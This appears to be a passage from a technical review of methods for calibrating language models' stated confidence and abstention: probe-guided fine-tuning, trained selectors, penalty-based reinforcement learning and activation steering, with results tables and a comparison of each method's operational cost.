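The reasoning model first answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times at a temperature of 1.5. Each response contains a chain of thought, an answer and a stated confidence. The probe reads the last token before the answer and gives a probability p. A program then replaces the stated confidence, and any confidence figure in the chain of thought, with 100p rounded to a whole number. The reasoning and the answer stay the same, even if the answer is wrong. For the wrong answer "York" described earlier, Qwen3-14B stated a confidence of 85, and the program changed it to 66 to match the probe's score.

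A new confidence figure can contradict the words around it, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. For each question, Xi and colleagues therefore check the responses in order, starting with the one whose probe score is closest to the question's average. They drop any response with multiple or inconsistent confidence figures, and a second model rates how well the wording of each remaining response fits the new figure. They add the first response that scores 5 out of 5 to the training set.

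Finally, they fine-tune the base model, an earlier version without the reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen, they give the confidence tokens extra weight, because a few digits would otherwise contribute little to the loss compared with a long chain of thought. A question-level variant assigns each response the average of the question's 20 probe scores. This suits the probe, which distinguishes between questions better than between answers to the same question.

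The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and averages for the three datasets outside the training domain.

| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | Other three, ECE | Other three, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned, confidence not overwritten | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on share of samples correct | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
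| Fine-tuned on answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Fine-tuned on probe score | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.056 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning on probe scores improved ranking as well as calibration. Outside the training domain, it closed about two thirds of the AUROC gap between stated confidence and the probe. If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, a filter that keeps 70% of the right answers would have a precision of about 49% instead of 38%. Part of that gain comes from accuracy, which rose by two points because training started from the base model.

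Fine-tuning without overwriting the confidence left the ECE at 0.522, so most of the improvement comes from the new labels. The share of a question's samples that are correct estimates the model's accuracy more closely than the probe does, but training on it produced a worse student than training on the probe's scores. To find out why, Xi and colleagues kept the numerical values of the accuracy labels and reassigned them in the order of the probe scores. This alone reduced the ECE outside the training domain from about 0.23 to 0.145. They suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own hidden state, whereas some differences in measured accuracy can only be memorised question by question.

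ConfTuner, an existing method, trains the final confidence figure directly on graded answers without a probe, using a loss based on squared error. Outside the training domain it had the best AUROC of the fine-tuned models, which matters more for a filter than a slightly lower ECE. Xi and colleagues ran it only once, and the final confidence figure often differed from the one in the chain of thought. Even so, the result suggests that a model can learn from graded answers to rank its own answers without a probe.

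The second model, Ministral, improved in the same way. Its average ECE outside the training domain fell from 0.634 to 0.140, and its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.783. With question-level labels, ECE fell to 0.089 and AUROC rose to 0.789. On multiple-choice questions, however, Qwen learned the probe's main weakness along with its scores and remained confident in wrong answers that it gave consistently.

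### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried to train a model's stated confidence without using a probe, and registered the plan before collecting the evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and each question's confidence label was set by how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it measures how often the answers are correct rather than how often they agree, so it requires reference answers.

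Under the plan, the model trained only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the low-confidence labels, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped at that point under its registered rules.

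In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, including those it got wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence labels scored 0.501, so the content of the labels mattered. But the change was tested on only one model with one random seed, and accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

The rescued model wrote either 5% or 95% for almost every answer, so only one threshold is useful. Showing only the answers marked 95% gives a coverage of 50% and a precision of 77%, or about 384 right answers per 1,000 questions. The original model without a filter gives 572. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC was only 0.616.

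### A trained policy against a separate selector

A model can learn when to abstain, rather than stating a confidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training a separate selector to check finished answers. Both approaches started from Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off.

Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The prompt gave the model a confidence threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and "I don't know" zero, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds t. They tried four training recipes with three random seeds each. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85.

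The selector is a LoRA adapter that reads a question and a proposed answer and predicts "True" or "False". It is a trained version of P(True), not a linear probe. Terven and colleagues trained it on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then calibrated its scores on 500 others. As a baseline, they calibrated the original model's P(True) on the same 500.

The table averages results over the two test thresholds, except that the error rates pool all answers shown. Always abstaining would score zero.

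| Method | TriviaQA, coverage | TriviaQA, error rate | TriviaQA, mean score | NQ-open, coverage | NQ-open, error rate | NQ-open, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning recipe | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
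| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector on average answered more questions than the calibrated P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, 0.85, where the P(True) filter showed only two of 2,000 answers and the selector showed 21%, with an error rate of 11%. At 0.65, both filters showed about 40% of answers, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the P(True) filter.

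When the dataset was changed to NQ-open, the selector still ranked answers better than the original P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. But its score was no longer positive, because 46% of its answers were wrong and a threshold of 0.65 requires an error rate below 35% for a positive score.

Strict grading explains some of this shortfall. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed form after normalisation. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades raised the selector's score on NQ-open to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero, and hardly changed its lead on TriviaQA.

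The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Differences between the recipes changed sign from seed to seed. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two points, even when the training reward followed the threshold.

Part of the difficulty lies in how this training compares responses. It gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. With cᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, if all n responses are answers, then

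$$A_i = (c_i - t) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(c_j - t) = c_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} c_j$$

If none of the samples abstain, the threshold cancels out and the model gets no training signal about the penalty for a mistake. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this caused the differences between seeds. Each run used only 504 questions, so the results are weak evidence of what a longer run could achieve. Even so, the twelve runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours to train three selectors.

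### Penalising wrong answers during training

Reinforcement learning worked more clearly in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. They train a separate model for each penalty c. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard MATH problems and for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions from MedMCQA.

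| Penalty c | Break-even probability | MATH, coverage | MATH, precision | MedMCQA, coverage | MedMCQA, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | under 1% | – |

A small penalty for wrong answers worked well on MATH. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% of problems, while right answers fell by less than one point. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers by another 3.5 points but lowered right answers by 25 points, so the model lost about seven right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That trade is still worthwhile when the penalty is 10.

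Coverage fell much more on the medical questions. With a penalty of 5, the model answered only 6% of questions correctly, down from 50% with no penalty. With a penalty of 10, it abstained almost every time, which is consistent with the reward because no medical model reached a precision of 91%.

Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models abstained on the right problems by looking at how the model trained without a penalty did on them. On the 154 MATH problems where the model with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained, the model without a penalty was right 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall, so the abstentions were far from random. On the 878 problems where the model with a penalty of 10 mostly abstained, the model without a penalty was right 75% of the time.

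They also tried training one model for all penalties by putting the penalty in the prompt. Raising it from 0 to 10 changed the abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 between the separately trained models. A fixed set of models can still offer some choice if each problem a model declines to answer goes to a model with a lower penalty. On MATH, stopping after the model with a penalty of 1 gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong answers, with about 1.5 queries per problem.

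Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a model trained by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. At a penalty of 10, Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. The confidence model, with its threshold at the break-even value of 0.91, got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. It scored higher with a threshold of 0.83, where it got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong, for 23 points per 100 problems instead of 17. Reinforced Hesitation scored 35, so the better threshold would have closed about a third of the gap.

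### Pushing the hidden state towards "unknown"

If a probe can detect doubt along some direction in the hidden state, pushing the state in that direction might make the model abstain. This is called steering, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether the best direction for detection is also the best one for steering.

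They collected hidden states for two classes of text, such as true and false answers, and built a range of directions between a probe and the difference between the two class averages:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages, Σ describes how the states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within a class, which helps a probe separate the classes. As λ grows, the direction approaches μ₁ − μ₀. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

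For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between averages.

For abstention, they used 4,000 PopQA questions and labelled a question "unknown" if none of six attempts was right. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate. Uncertain errors are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further samples, and confident errors are wrong answers that it repeated in at least four.

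| Model | Uncertain errors, average difference | Uncertain errors, probe | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, average difference | Correct answers, average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 32 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The probe direction was clearly worse than the difference between averages only for Llama. For Qwen and Gemma, the two caused about the same amount of abstention. Steering had little effect on the confident errors in any of the three models.

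The "unknown" direction may also reflect the models' habit of abstaining more than it reflects doubt about an answer. They already abstained on most of the questions, and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction based on wrong answers alone.

Another experiment steered the models only on questions that a probe flagged. The aim was to keep at least 80% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors while cutting those on correct answers by at least half. Only Qwen met this target. When the entropy of the first answer token determined which questions to steer on, only Llama met it, so neither signal was consistently better.

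### Access, cost and control

The routes differ in what an operator needs to run them and in how easily the operator can change or check the result.

| Route | Access needed in use | Extra computation per question | Adjustable threshold | Checking withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe as a filter | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes | Grade the stored answers |
| Confidence trained on probe scores | Text only | A few tokens | Yes, in whole numbers | Grade the stored answers |
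| Separate selector | The answer's text and the selector's token probabilities | One scoring pass | Yes | Grade the stored answers |
| Reinforced Hesitation | Text only | None | No, one model per penalty | Needs another model's answers |
| Steering | Hidden states | Almost none | Only by changing the strength and running again | Run again without steering |

A method that needs only text in use can still need access to the model's internals during training. Probe-guided self-distillation requires hidden states to build the training set, and fine-tuning requires access to the weights. Customers of a closed model therefore depend on the provider to add either method. A selector might avoid this problem because it reads only the question and the proposed answer. Terven and colleagues tested theirs only on answers from the model it was built on, so how well it would work on another company's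 model is unknown.

A filter that scores finished answers is the easiest to audit. The operator can grade a sample of the withheld answers to see how many were right, and can change the threshold without running the model again. When a model is trained to abstain, its abstentions leave no answer to grade, so Mohamadi and colleagues had to use their model without a penalty to judge them.

Fine-tuning the model that writes the answers can change the answers as well as the confidence, so its accuracy must also be measured again. Accuracy rose by about two points in the Qwen model that Xi and colleagues fine-tuned and fell by more than seven in the Gemma model that Cacioli fine-tuned. A separate probe or selector leaves the original answers unchanged.
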